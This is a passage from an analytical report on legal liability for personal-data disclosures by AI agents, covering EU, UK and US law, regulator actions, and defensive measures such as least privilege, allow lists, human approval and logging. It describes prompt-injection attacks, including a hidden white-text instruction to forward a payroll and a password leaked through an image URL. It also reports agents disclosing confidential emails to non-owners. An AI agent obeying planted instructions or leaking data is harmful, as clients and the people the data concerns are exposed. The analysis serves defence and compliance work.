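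British courts may take these judgments into account but need not follow them, because the Court gave them after the United Kingdom left the EU. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a case about pension statements that an administrator posted to police officers' old addresses. It set no minimum level of seriousness for damage, but required any fear of misuse to be well founded.

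### Blaming the agent

The Court of Justice case *GP v juris GmbH* (C-741/21, 2024) began when a German lawyer told the legal database company juris to stop using his data for marketing. Juris kept sending him advertising leaflets, and he claimed compensation. Juris replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee may have failed to follow instructions.

The Court held that this was not enough to avoid liability. A controller has to make sure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. It can avoid liability only by proving that no breach of its own duties caused the damage. The Court reasoned that controllers could otherwise undermine the right to compensation simply by blaming their staff.

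Whatever an AI agent does with personal data is part of the controller's own processing, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes operations carried out by automated means. The deployer therefore has even less room to blame someone else than juris had. It would not help the deployer to object that an AI agent is not a person, although Article 29 applies to "any person acting under the authority of the controller" and Article 32(4), on which the Court also relied, applies to "any natural person".

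The deployer has a better argument if it took appropriate measures and the agent made a mistake anyway. The Court describes liability under Article 82 as based on fault, which is presumed until the controller proves otherwise. The claimant could answer that sending a payroll to a stranger is unlawful however good the firm's security was, because the firm had no lawful basis for sending it. The claimant could add that the accountants' own system sent the email, whereas hackers took the Bulgarian agency's data. *MediaMarktSaturn* supports the deployer, since the Court treated a mistaken handover as a question about the shop's security measures.

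Even so, a shop assistant's slip at a busy counter is easier to excuse than an AI agent's error that the firm could have found by testing. The agent's fault might also affect every client. Neither judgment concerned AI, but Spain has had its first reported data breach by an AI agent, so a court may soon have to decide whether such an error can be excused in the same way as an employee's.

### A French fine and an Irish warning

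On 22 December 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the software company Nexpublica France €1.7 million for breaking Article 32. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, summarises the decision in *Data breach*. Local centres for disabled people used Nexpublica's software to manage relations with the public. In November 2022 Nexpublica's customers reported that the software gave access to documents about other people.

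The CNIL found that Nexpublica's information system had many weaknesses and that the company had negligently let structural problems persist. In setting the fine, it considered the company's finances, its neglect of basic security principles, the number of people affected and the sensitivity of the data, which could reveal a disability. The EDPB calls Nexpublica the controller, which is surprising because its customers used the software for their own work. This makes little difference because Article 32 also binds processors.

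An agent that shows one user another user's records would raise much the same issue. The CNIL's reasoning suggests that a deployer is most at risk when it knows about such a fault and keeps the agent running.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026, warns that an agent connected to someone's email or messages can also read data about the people who wrote to them. Those people are unlikely to know the agent exists.

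Several companies, which the regulator does not name, had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The companies promised not to do so after discussions with the regulator, which considers such training non-compliant with the GDPR. The regulator also told them not to train on sensitive categories of data, such as health data, unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

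The statement mostly concerns what providers do with data, not how deployers should secure their agents. If the companies keep their promises, their models are less likely to repeat something from a private message.

### Reasonable security in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest US provision to Article 82 is section 1798.150 of the California Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Kibby's *Security breach litigation* describes the CCPA as the only comprehensive state privacy law that lets individuals sue.

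Under the text that FindLaw publishes, the claim covers only unauthorised "access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" of certain unencrypted data that results from the business's failure to maintain reasonable security. The data must be of a listed kind, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical information, or an email address with its password. Claimants don't have to prove any financial loss. The statute originally set damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or the actual loss if that was higher. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) reports that an inflation adjustment raised the range to $107 to $799. The next adjustment is due in January 2027.

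Suppose that a large retailer's agent emails a supplier an unencrypted file with the names and Social Security numbers of 10,000 Californian employees. If they all sue together and win, the statutory damages are:

- at least 10,000 × $107 = $1.07 million
- at most 10,000 × $799 = $7.99 million

The court chooses a figure in that range by considering, among other things, how serious, wilful and prolonged the misconduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. If the file had contained only names and salaries, the employees would probably have no claim under this section, because salaries are not on the list. Before suing for these sums, claimants must give the business 30 days' notice, and they cannot seek the money if the business cures the violation in that time. Improving security after a breach doesn't count as a cure for that breach. The retailer would do better to argue that it cured the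 violation by persuading the supplier to delete the file unread.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California held that section 1798.150 covers negligent disclosures, including those by a business's own agents, and rejected businesses' argument that it covers only hacking. The ruling came in a case against PHH Mortgage, according to JD Supra's *District Court’s Ruling Could Signal New Wave of CCPA Litigation*. The judge meant agents in the legal sense, but the ruling should also cover disclosures by software, since it doesn't depend on who or what made the disclosure. Skadden's *District Court Rulings Could Signal Expansion of California Consumer Privacy Right* (2025) describes two earlier rulings that applied the section to tracking technology on companies' websites. The PHH ruling only let the case continue, so the claimants still have to prove that the company's security was unreasonable.

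The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices nationwide. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this power against a hotel group over weak data security. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), file-sharing software on a medical laboratory's computer had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients, and the FTC ordered the laboratory to maintain a reasonable security programme. Another appeals court cancelled the order because it didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

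Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. These details come from one unnamed source, and a demand for documents does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

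The inquiry concerns providers, but the request for marketing materials is relevant to deployers too. The FTC can also act against deceptive practices, so a deployer that promises customers its agent will never share their data could face FTC action if the promise is untrue, even if its security was reasonable.

Health data has its own federal law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Under HIPAA, health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them must assess the risks to electronic records and take reasonable precautions. A clinic also needs a specific contract with an AI provider before the provider handles patient data, so a clinic without one can break the rules even if no data leaks. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA and have to rely on regulators or other laws.

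### Negligence and the need for concrete harm

People whom these statutes do not cover may have to sue in negligence, and state courts disagree about whether an organisation has a general duty to safeguard personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania healthcare group and used some of it to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees alleged that the group had failed to use adequate encryption, firewalls and authentication.

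The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived it. It reasoned that the group had created the risk by requiring its employees to hand over the data and then storing it on internet-connected computers without adequate security, so it had to take reasonable care. The court also let the employees claim for purely financial loss, which courts are usually reluctant to allow.

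The Georgia Supreme Court took the other side in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019). A state employee had accidentally emailed about 1,000 people a spreadsheet containing the names and Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 others. The court rejected the negligence claim because Georgia law contained no general duty to safeguard personal information. An AI agent's misdirected email would closely resemble this one, so a deployer in Georgia would cite the case. The deployer might still lose to its own employees, because an employer may owe its workers a more specific duty. A federal appeals court applying Georgia law let a former employee sue over a data breach on that basis in *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023).

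The Pennsylvania approach seems more convincing for agents, because a deployer chooses to connect the agent to the data and to an email account, and the people the data describes usually have no say.

Claimants in federal court must also show a concrete harm to have standing under the Constitution. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The class had 8,185 members, but the company had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the relevant period. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 people had suffered a concrete harm from the reports. The other 6,332 lacked standing to claim damages over the reports, even though a federal statute gave them a right to sue.

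A risk of future harm may justify an injunction but does not by itself support a claim for damages. If the accountants' agent sent the payroll to one other client and nobody misused it, a federal court might therefore dismiss the employees' claim. The employees would have a stronger case if the recipient had read it, since *TransUnion* recognises the disclosure of private information as a possible concrete harm. But American privacy law has traditionally required wide publicity rather than disclosure to one person.

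The Supreme Court also doubted that giving information to the vendors who printed the company's letters counted as publishing it. A deployer whose employee pasted a payroll into a chatbot would probably compare the AI provider to a printing vendor. The comparison is strongest under enterprise terms and weaker if the provider may use the text for its own purposes.

State courts can apply their own rules on standing, so a Californian who has lost no money may do better bringing a CCPA claim in state court than in federal court.

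### How the burden of proof affects a claim

| Claim | Who has to prove the quality of the security | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | The controller must prove that it was appropriate | Financial loss or distress, however slight |
| CCPA, section 1798.150 | The claimant must prove that it was unreasonable | None for statutory damages, but concrete harm in federal court |
| Negligence, where a duty exists | The claimant must prove that it was careless | Actual loss |
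| FTC unfairness case | The FTC must prove that the practice was unfair | Substantial injury to consumers, actual or likely |

Suppose the accountants' agent kept no logs, and nobody can work out why it attached the payroll. In the European Union, the firm would probably lose the argument about security, because it has the burden of proof and no evidence to meet it. In an American negligence suit, the missing logs could instead weaken the employees' case.

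American claimants have a partial remedy in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Employees who reach this stage can demand the firm's contracts, test results and internal emails about the agent. Courts in most EU countries order much less disclosure, so European claimants would find it very hard to win if they also had to prove poor security.

Successful claimants in Europe may receive very little. In a 2024 case about data that strangers had harvested from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be suitable compensation for a mere loss of control over such data. Few people would go to court for that amount, though if 10,000 people each received it, the total would be €1 million, close to the minimum in the California example. But an American class action for damages normally includes everyone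 affected unless they opt out, whereas in Germany people have to join. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected an attempt to claim for millions of iPhone users at once without proving what each had suffered.

The employees in the payroll example would therefore have a better chance of establishing a breach in Europe, but the firm could have to pay more in California. European deployers have an additional reason to keep records of how they configured and tested an agent, since they may need those records to win. An American deployer may worry that such records will help its opponents in discovery, and records of warnings it ignored certainly would. But it would still need its own evidence to answer a claimant whose expert called its security unreasonable.

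## Choosing protective measures

An expert who calls a deployer's security unreasonable has to say what the deployer should have done instead. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), has one of the most detailed public lists of measures for AI agents, with several dozen entries. It concerns personal data, but most of the measures protect trade secrets and client files equally well. The list is only guidance, but a Spanish deployer that ignored it would have to explain why to the AEPD. The AEPD also warns against adding measures without evidence that each one serves a purpose, which it calls "security theatre".

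Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, covers similar ground in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is also guidance. IMDA added case studies and advice on third-party agents in May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Many of the measures depend on earlier ones. For example, a rule that keeps payroll files away from an agent works only if the system can identify those files.

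### Listing and labelling the information

A deployer therefore starts by listing the information it holds and labelling it with details such as whose it is and how sensitive it is. The AEPD notes that labels can apply to a whole file or to one part of it, such as the recipients of an email. Emails, reports and meeting minutes are the hardest to label because they have no fixed format, so the AEPD suggests software that labels them automatically. Secrets in these documents also tend to go unmarked, as they did in the invented inbox in *Agents of Chaos*.

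Labels block disclosures only when other software uses them to apply data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which can stop an employee from pasting a labelled contract into a chatbot or an agent from attaching it to an email. How much these rules limit an agent's usefulness depends on how carefully staff apply the labels. If they mark everything confidential, the agent can't do its work, and some staff will turn to private accounts that have no DLP rules.

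In a trade secret case, labels are evidence that the owner treated the information as secret. They can also warn a recipient, although xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI failed despite the label on a slide. Article 25 of the GDPR requires a controller to limit an agent to the data the agent needs, which the controller can hardly do without knowing what data it has.

### The Copilot fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that answers questions using a person's emails and files. Customers can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes anything labelled confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working as intended. The author sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose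 the content.

In January 2026 the rule was failing for Sent Items and Drafts, and Copilot was summarising labelled emails from those folders for users. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory dated 3 February and was distributing a fix a week later.

Microsoft replied that nobody had seen anything they weren't already entitled to see. This is plausible, because people are normally entitled to read emails they wrote. If Microsoft is right, the fault did not in itself disclose anything to a stranger or a colleague. But customers had written the rule to keep the text away from the assistant, whose summary could end up in a document without the label. A client's contract might also forbid the use of AI on its papers, and a summary could then put the deployer in breach even if nobody new had read them.

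Most deployers seem to have taken reasonable measures beforehand. They had labelled the emails and written the rule, and they had no access to Microsoft's code. However, the fault was easy to find by sending a labelled email and asking Copilot about it. Office365ITPros criticises Microsoft for missing it, since confidential emails obviously end up in Sent Items. A small firm could fairly leave that check to Microsoft. A hospital or a large law firm should probably have run it too, and should have kept Copilot away from its most sensitive mailboxes so that their protection did not depend on a single rule.

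Once Microsoft published the advisory, a deployer that read it and left Copilot running on its most sensitive mailboxes was taking a known risk. The French regulator fined Nexpublica partly for letting known faults persist.

The law gives deployers some support for relying on a provider. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, and an exclusion rule is probably such an instruction. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a controller for processing that a processor carries out on its behalf, unless the controller cannot reasonably be considered to have agreed to it. A deployer whose written rule forbade the processing has a good argument that this exception applies.

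A deployer can fairly expect an advertised control to work and to be told promptly when it doesn't. In the Copilot case, 13 days passed between the first customer report and the date of the advisory, and a contract could require faster notice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) proposes a wider division of responsibility, in which a provider that operates the agent platform secures the service and keeps its customers separate, while the deployer decides what the agent can access and when it needs approval. This division makes sense because only the deployer knows which employees may see which files, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in leaving those decisions to its customers. The IMDA says that if a product lacks features such as a log of the agent's actions, the deployer should keep sensitive data away from it or consider another product.

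### Giving the agent its own identity and limited access

An agent that logs in with an employee's password can open anything the employee can, and the records can't show which of them opened it. Giving the agent its own account avoids both problems. An administrator can restrict or suspend that account without locking out the employee, and can apply the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access the task requires. The IMDA suggests that users should never be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. After its own test agents read secrets stored in its systems, OpenAI recommended credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task.

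The accountancy firm could apply this by starting a separate session for each client. In the first client's session, the agent can open that client's tax returns but not its payroll or any other client's folder. It then can't attach the wrong client's folder to an email, even if it misunderstands the task. The AEPD would also limit access for each step within a task. When an agent answers an email, the step that checks the spelling doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message doesn't need to analyse its content.

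Limiting an agent's access makes the agent less likely to show, send or obtain information improperly, but it can still misuse the access it needs. For example, an agent allowed to email a client its tax return might send the return to a director who left last year.

Narrow access can make an agent much less useful, because much of its value lies in finding its own way through a task. If nobody knows in advance which files it will need, it has to stop repeatedly and ask for access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this problem as an open question. It also raises the question of how to judge whether a user may see the combined result when an agent draws on several sources. For example, an employee might be allowed to see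 a project list, a hiring freeze notice and an office lease, but not the planned closure that a summary of all three would reveal.

The NIST paper considers how to adapt existing standards to agents. One such standard, OAuth, lets software act for a user with a limited digital token instead of the user's password. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST is planning a project to demonstrate agent identity in practice. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the page for the planned project, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a later step. The project will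 begin with agents inside a company and will not initially cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

An American claimant therefore can't yet cite a finished NIST standard for agent identity that a deployer failed to meet. That gives deployers only limited reassurance, because least privilege is a long-established principle of computer security. It also has the strongest legal support of these measures, in Articles 5 and 25 of the GDPR. Rockwell's vault applied the same principle to paper documents.

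### Separating memory between users and clients

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. The AEPD describes a range of designs for this long-term memory. At one end, the agent puts everything in a single store and chooses what to use. At the other, it has a separate store for each purpose, case and user.

If all clients share one store, the accountants' agent could remember one client's production costs and use them when advising a competitor. An outsider might also reconstruct the costs from a series of questions that each look harmless, a technique the AEPD calls "model leakage". A separate store for each client prevents both, provided the software enforces the separation. It also limits the harm from prompt injection, because an instruction planted in one client's documents can't remain in memory and affect work for another.

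The drawback of separating tasks is that the agent learns less. If it works out how to correct an error in the tax software for one client, it may have to work it out again for the next. The AEPD proposes letting all tasks share the organisation's general procedures and separating everything else. Someone still has to decide which of the agent's notes are general. A note such as "This supplier always inflates its freight charges" is useful experience but may also be a client's confidential information.

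Separation can fail in the AI model, which may process and log the text of every task. The AEPD therefore advises deployers to have the model keep almost no record of what it processes, and to store the necessary records separately for each purpose. If an outside company runs the model, whether the deployer can do this depends on that company's enterprise terms.

Professional rules, including the American Bar Association's opinion on self-learning tools, strongly support this measure. In *Bolkiah*, KPMG had tried to keep Prince Jefri's information away from staff working on a new investigation. The House of Lords found its barrier inadequate and said that an effective barrier normally has to be an established part of the firm's organisation, not improvised for one case. A court could well take the same view of an accountancy firm that separated its agent's memory only after a client complained.

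### Limiting where the agent can send data

The usual way to control where data goes is an allow list, which names the services and addresses that the agent may contact and blocks all others. The email system or the network should enforce the list, because an agent can misunderstand or ignore an instruction to follow it. The list also has to cover more than email, because data can leave without the agent sending a message. The AEPD describes an attack in which a planted instruction tells an agent to load an image from the attacker's server and to include a password in the image's web address. The attacker then reads the password in the server's log.

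The list of approved recipients has to change with the task, so that an agent working on one client's file can write only to that client. A single list for the whole firm would not have prevented the accountants' mistake, because the client who received the wrong folder was an approved recipient.

The AEPD combines limits on sending with limits on access in its "Rule of 2", which it describes as a minimum that deployers must never breach. The rule began in 2021 as a security guideline for the Chromium web browser, and several authors later adapted it to AI agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

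- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change things or communicate with the outside.

Stealing data through prompt injection requires three conditions: the attacker can get an instruction to the agent, the agent has access to something worth stealing, and the data can get out. An agent should therefore meet at most two of these conditions in any one session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check applies.

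Suppose the accountants want an agent to answer their email. Anyone can write to the firm, the agent can open client files, and it sends its replies automatically. An attacker sends a message with a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward last year's payroll. No employee has to open the message for the attack to work. The firm can prevent it by giving up any one of the three properties:

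| What the firm gives up | What the agent can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Answer verified clients from their files | A person has to handle everyone else's email |
| Access to client files | Answer anyone about filing deadlines and opening hours | It can't answer questions about a client's own affairs |
| Unsupervised sending | Read any email, open the files and draft a reply | A person has to check every draft |

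The first option is weaker than it looks, because a verified client may forward a document that someone else wrote or lose control of an email account. The third seems best for most professional firms, since the agent still does most of the work. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, the agent might research a question on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

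Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only trustworthy documents can comply with the rule and still attach the wrong folder. The rule also does not distinguish between access to one phone number and access to six million tax records. It is most limiting for general-purpose assistants, which people want because they combine all three properties.

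No court appears to have applied the Rule of 2. The rule matters legally because Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers to consider the state of the art, and because they must prove in a compensation claim that their security was appropriate. A deployer whose agent had all three properties and no supervision would have to prove this despite a regulator's published warning.

### Requiring human approval

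For the riskiest steps, the system can pause and ask a person before it continues. Singapore's IMDA recommends this for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as sending communications or deleting data, and for unusual behaviour. The AEPD recommends the same, but its advice is not really independent, because it cites the IMDA framework elsewhere in its guide and gives an almost identical list, including the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

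Requiring a person's approval would have stopped the start-up's agent from sending its apology to Sridhar Vembu, and could stop agents from putting screenshots in public repositories. Approval works best when the request is short. An accountant who sees the recipient's name next to the name of the client whose folder is attached can spot a mismatch in seconds, but would probably miss it in a long log. OpenAI points out that approving the final message does not undo the agent's earlier access to sensitive records or stop a disclosure by another route.

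Checking emails takes the reviewer's time and attention. If the accountants' agent sends 300 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the firm spends two and a half hours a day on approvals. If it checks only the 40 that have attachments or go to new recipients, it spends 20 minutes. The shorter list may also be safer, because people who approve hundreds of correct emails tend to stop reading them. This is a form of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system because it has usually been right. The IMDA therefore recommends regular audits of the approvals. The AEPD says reviewers also need enough time, relevant training and real authority to refuse.

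Regulators expect some review, and the lack of it counted against Bee Cheng Hiang in Singapore. But approval can hurt a deployer in court. If an employee approves an email that contains a client's trade secret, the deployer can no longer say that nobody knew about the disclosure.

### The Meta exposure

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed an in-house agent's advice and exposed company and user data to colleagues for about two hours. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that Meta said no data had left the company.

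Meta also replied that a human could have given the same advice. This is true but a weak defence, because many companies already guard against bad advice from colleagues by requiring a second person to approve any change that opens a large store of user data. If Meta's systems had enforced such a check, the mistake would probably have done no harm, whoever had made it. The comparison also leaves out automation bias. Engineers usually know which colleagues understand a system, but they may trust an AI agent's confident answer more than it deserves.

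Whether Meta's measures were reasonable depends on what checks it had before the exposure, which the published accounts do not describe. The agent posted its answer without approval, which seems excusable because few companies would require approval for every reply on an internal forum. It is harder to excuse a system that let one employee expose so much user data by following a few wrong steps, especially at a company with Meta's resources. In Meta's favour, it ended the exposure within hours.

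Gidi Cohen runs Bonfy.AI, a security firm that sells a product for inspecting the content an agent handles. He told Knowles that traditional controls, including basic role-based permissions, don't help much in such cases because they don't inspect that content. His argument is not convincing here because the harm came from a change in who could open the data, and an ordinary permissions control could have required approval for that change.

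Meta's Rule of 2, published less than five months earlier, would not have helped. No attacker was involved, and Meta had said the rule did not cover agents' mistakes.

Meta built the agent in-house, so it could not blame an outside provider. A company that had bought a similar agent could fairly expect the provider to warn it that answers may be wrong, and to offer a setting that stops the agent from posting without approval. It could not expect the provider to know which of the company's engineers were entitled to see which data. Blaming the engineer would not be a good defence in Europe either. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in the *juris* case, and the AEPD warns against making the human supervisor responsible for faults in a system's design.

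### Recording what the agent does

A useful log shows which files the agent opened, on whose behalf, which tools it used and where it sent the results. Booth and colleagues also ask how to make such logs resistant to tampering, which matters if the agent can access the computer that stores them.

Software that monitors a log can limit the damage from a disclosure, although the log can't prevent the first one. The AEPD describes "circuit breakers", which stop an agent automatically when it does something abnormal, such as opening or transferring a very large number of files. If the accountants' agent normally opens five folders an hour, the firm could set the system to stop it at 20. Logs are also the main way for a deployer to discover that its agent has obtained another organisation's files.

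Logging creates risks for the people whose activity it records. A complete log contains extracts from client documents and can show how each employee spends the day, so it is itself protected information that someone could leak. The AEPD suggests recording only what is needed to trace the agent's actions, replacing names with codes, and deleting entries after a fixed period. If that period is very short, the entries needed to trace a disclosure may be deleted before anyone discovers it, which can take months.

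Article 5(2) of the GDPR supports logging most directly, because it requires controllers to be able to demonstrate their compliance.

### Writing the policy and training staff

A policy states which AI tools employees may use, what information they may enter and who may set up an agent. The AEPD warns that new tools let untrained employees build and connect their own agents within minutes, outside the company's controls. Training should explain what the approved agents can access and do. The IMDA adds that users should learn to recognise common failures, such as an agent that relies on an outdated policy.

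These measures mainly address what employees enter into outside services. If a firm bans every chatbot and offers no alternative, some employees will use private accounts, and the firm cannot see or delete what they enter there. An approved tool on enterprise terms usually protects the information better than an unenforced ban.

Courts and regulators expect organisations to have a policy for protecting information. Singapore's regulator noted that Bee Cheng Hiang did not have one for AI tools, and American courts often look at confidentiality rules and training when deciding whether a trade secret owner took reasonable measures. But after the Bulgarian tax agency case, a written policy proves little in Europe unless the deployer can also show how it was enforced.

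## Testing how often the system discloses information

A deployer can show that its rules work only by testing them. Regular testing is also part of the security duty in Article 32 of the GDPR, so a deployer that never tests its agent may breach that article even if the agent has not leaked anything.

In negligence, a firm is normally liable only for foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable firm would have anticipated. If an afternoon of trial runs would have shown the accountants' agent attaching the wrong folder, a court will probably decide that the firm should have anticipated the mistake. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy is predicting how jurors may react rather than stating a rule of law, but a deployer with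 no test results would have little evidence against either conclusion.

A single labelled email could have revealed the Copilot fault, because the fault followed a fixed pattern. Agents are usually less consistent. One may handle a file correctly nine times and send it to the wrong person on the tenth, so the tester needs many trials to estimate how often this happens.

### Deciding what counts as a disclosure

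The tester also has to define what counts as a disclosure. Searching the agent's messages for card numbers would miss a leaked plan to close a factory, and would wrongly flag a card number that the agent sent to the bank that issued it. Most researchers therefore use contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information should be passed on only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was shared. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which the sender may pass it on.

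An employer may send an employee's salary to its accountants so that they can run the payroll. If the accountants send the same figure to another client, the disclosure is improper, although only the sender and recipient have changed. A recipient can also work out a secret that the message never states. In a pilot test reported in *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), a meeting agenda revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review by mentioning "remediation actions".

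Contextual integrity is not a legal test, but it fits the law fairly well. The English test for breach of confidence also depends on the circumstances in which someone shared the information, and the GDPR ties the use of personal data to the purpose of collection. However, Fu and colleagues count office gossip and jokes as sensitive, and few courts would protect these. A tester who looks only at norms could also miss a contract that forbids putting a document into any AI tool. A deployer should therefore add the information covered by its own contracts and legal duties to the list of what the agent must not send.

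### Measured disclosure rates

Four studies from 2026 measured how often agents disclose information during office and personal tasks, using invented data and no attacker. The two not mentioned above are *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026).

| Study | What the researchers ran | Tasks with a disclosure | With a privacy instruction | With an added check |
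|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 12 agents using 8 models; 936 tasks, five runs each (56,160 runs) | 32.5% to 94.4% on the first run | Not tested | Not tested |
| Staab and colleagues | 6 models; 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences | 10.5% to 31.9% | Changed by at most 3.2 points (3 models) | 3.4% to 9.3% |
| Wang and Zhang | 5 models; 389 tasks | 46.8% on average | 43.0% | 17.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | 9 older models; 125 company tasks | 15.8% to 50.9% | 21.3%, down from 27.8% (GPT-5 only) | Not tested |

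In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, a recruiter wanted to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background check. Of the 12 agents tested, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest disclosure rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest. All 12 completed at least 93% of the tasks, so competence did not prevent disclosures.

The 94.4% rate comes from tests designed to make leaks more likely, so a claimant would be wrong to quote it as the rate in normal office work. Staab and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, worded requests to encourage oversharing (for example, by asking for a self-contained briefing), and planted traps, such as sensitive text inside an item that the agent had to forward. The figures are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will leak in a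 particular firm.

Claude Opus 5 leaked information on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code but on 43.6% in OpenClaw, another program that connects models to tools. A deployer therefore can't predict how its own agent will behave from a provider's test of the model alone. The type of information made an even larger difference. Across the 12 agents, the average disclosure rate was 17.1% for credit card details, 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Agents seem to protect information that looks secret, but a bid price or a supplier's discount looks like ordinary business text, so its disclosure rate may be closer to that of booking details.

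Longer pieces of work give an agent more chances to disclose protected information. Staab and colleagues tested agents on sequences of about six tasks, and the share of sequences without a disclosure ranged from 13.0% to 52.9%. For every model, at least 85% of the disclosures came on tasks where the agent had done what the user wanted. A deployer that waits for users to complain will therefore miss most disclosures, because a user who got the desired result has little reason to complain and the recipient may say nothing.

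A low rate can also mean that the agent says too little. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate in Fu and colleagues' study, but it passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed. The privacy instruction reduced the share of needed information that GPT-5 passed on from 93% to 81%.

Instructions did little in the other studies either. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked slightly more often after Staab and colleagues told it to preserve privacy. Wang and Zhang's study is the best evidence on filters because it compares an instruction with a filter on the same tasks. Their filter is a second AI system that lists the facts the agent reads. Before the agent sends a message, the filter checks whether the recipient should have each fact, then lets it through, replaces it with something vaguer or blocks it. This cut the average disclosure rate from 46.8% to 17.8% and left the agents' helpfulness almost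 unchanged. A filter that checked only for data identifying other people was less effective, with a disclosure rate of 26.5%.

The filter failed to list 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents read, so it could not stop the agents from disclosing them. Wang and Zhang also warn against relying on it to stop an attacker, because messages go through if it breaks down. AI judges decided what counted as a disclosure, and nobody had checked their verdicts against human ones. Even so, a deployer whose only safeguard is an instruction to respect confidentiality will find it hard to defend that choice given these studies. A deployer with a filter still needs to limit what the agent can open, since 17.8% is far too high for client files.

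The test on Danny's invented inbox in *Agents of Chaos* does not measure how often an agent discloses information, but it shows how serious a single disclosure can be. The agent gave a researcher who was not its owner emails containing an unredacted Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. In another case, an agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that were unrelated to that person. A claimant could cite either case to show that such a disclosure was foreseeable.

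### Reading a clean result

Suppose the accountants run their agent on 300 test tasks and find no disclosures. The true rate could still be above zero, because an agent that leaks once in 1,000 tasks will usually get through 300 without a leak. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

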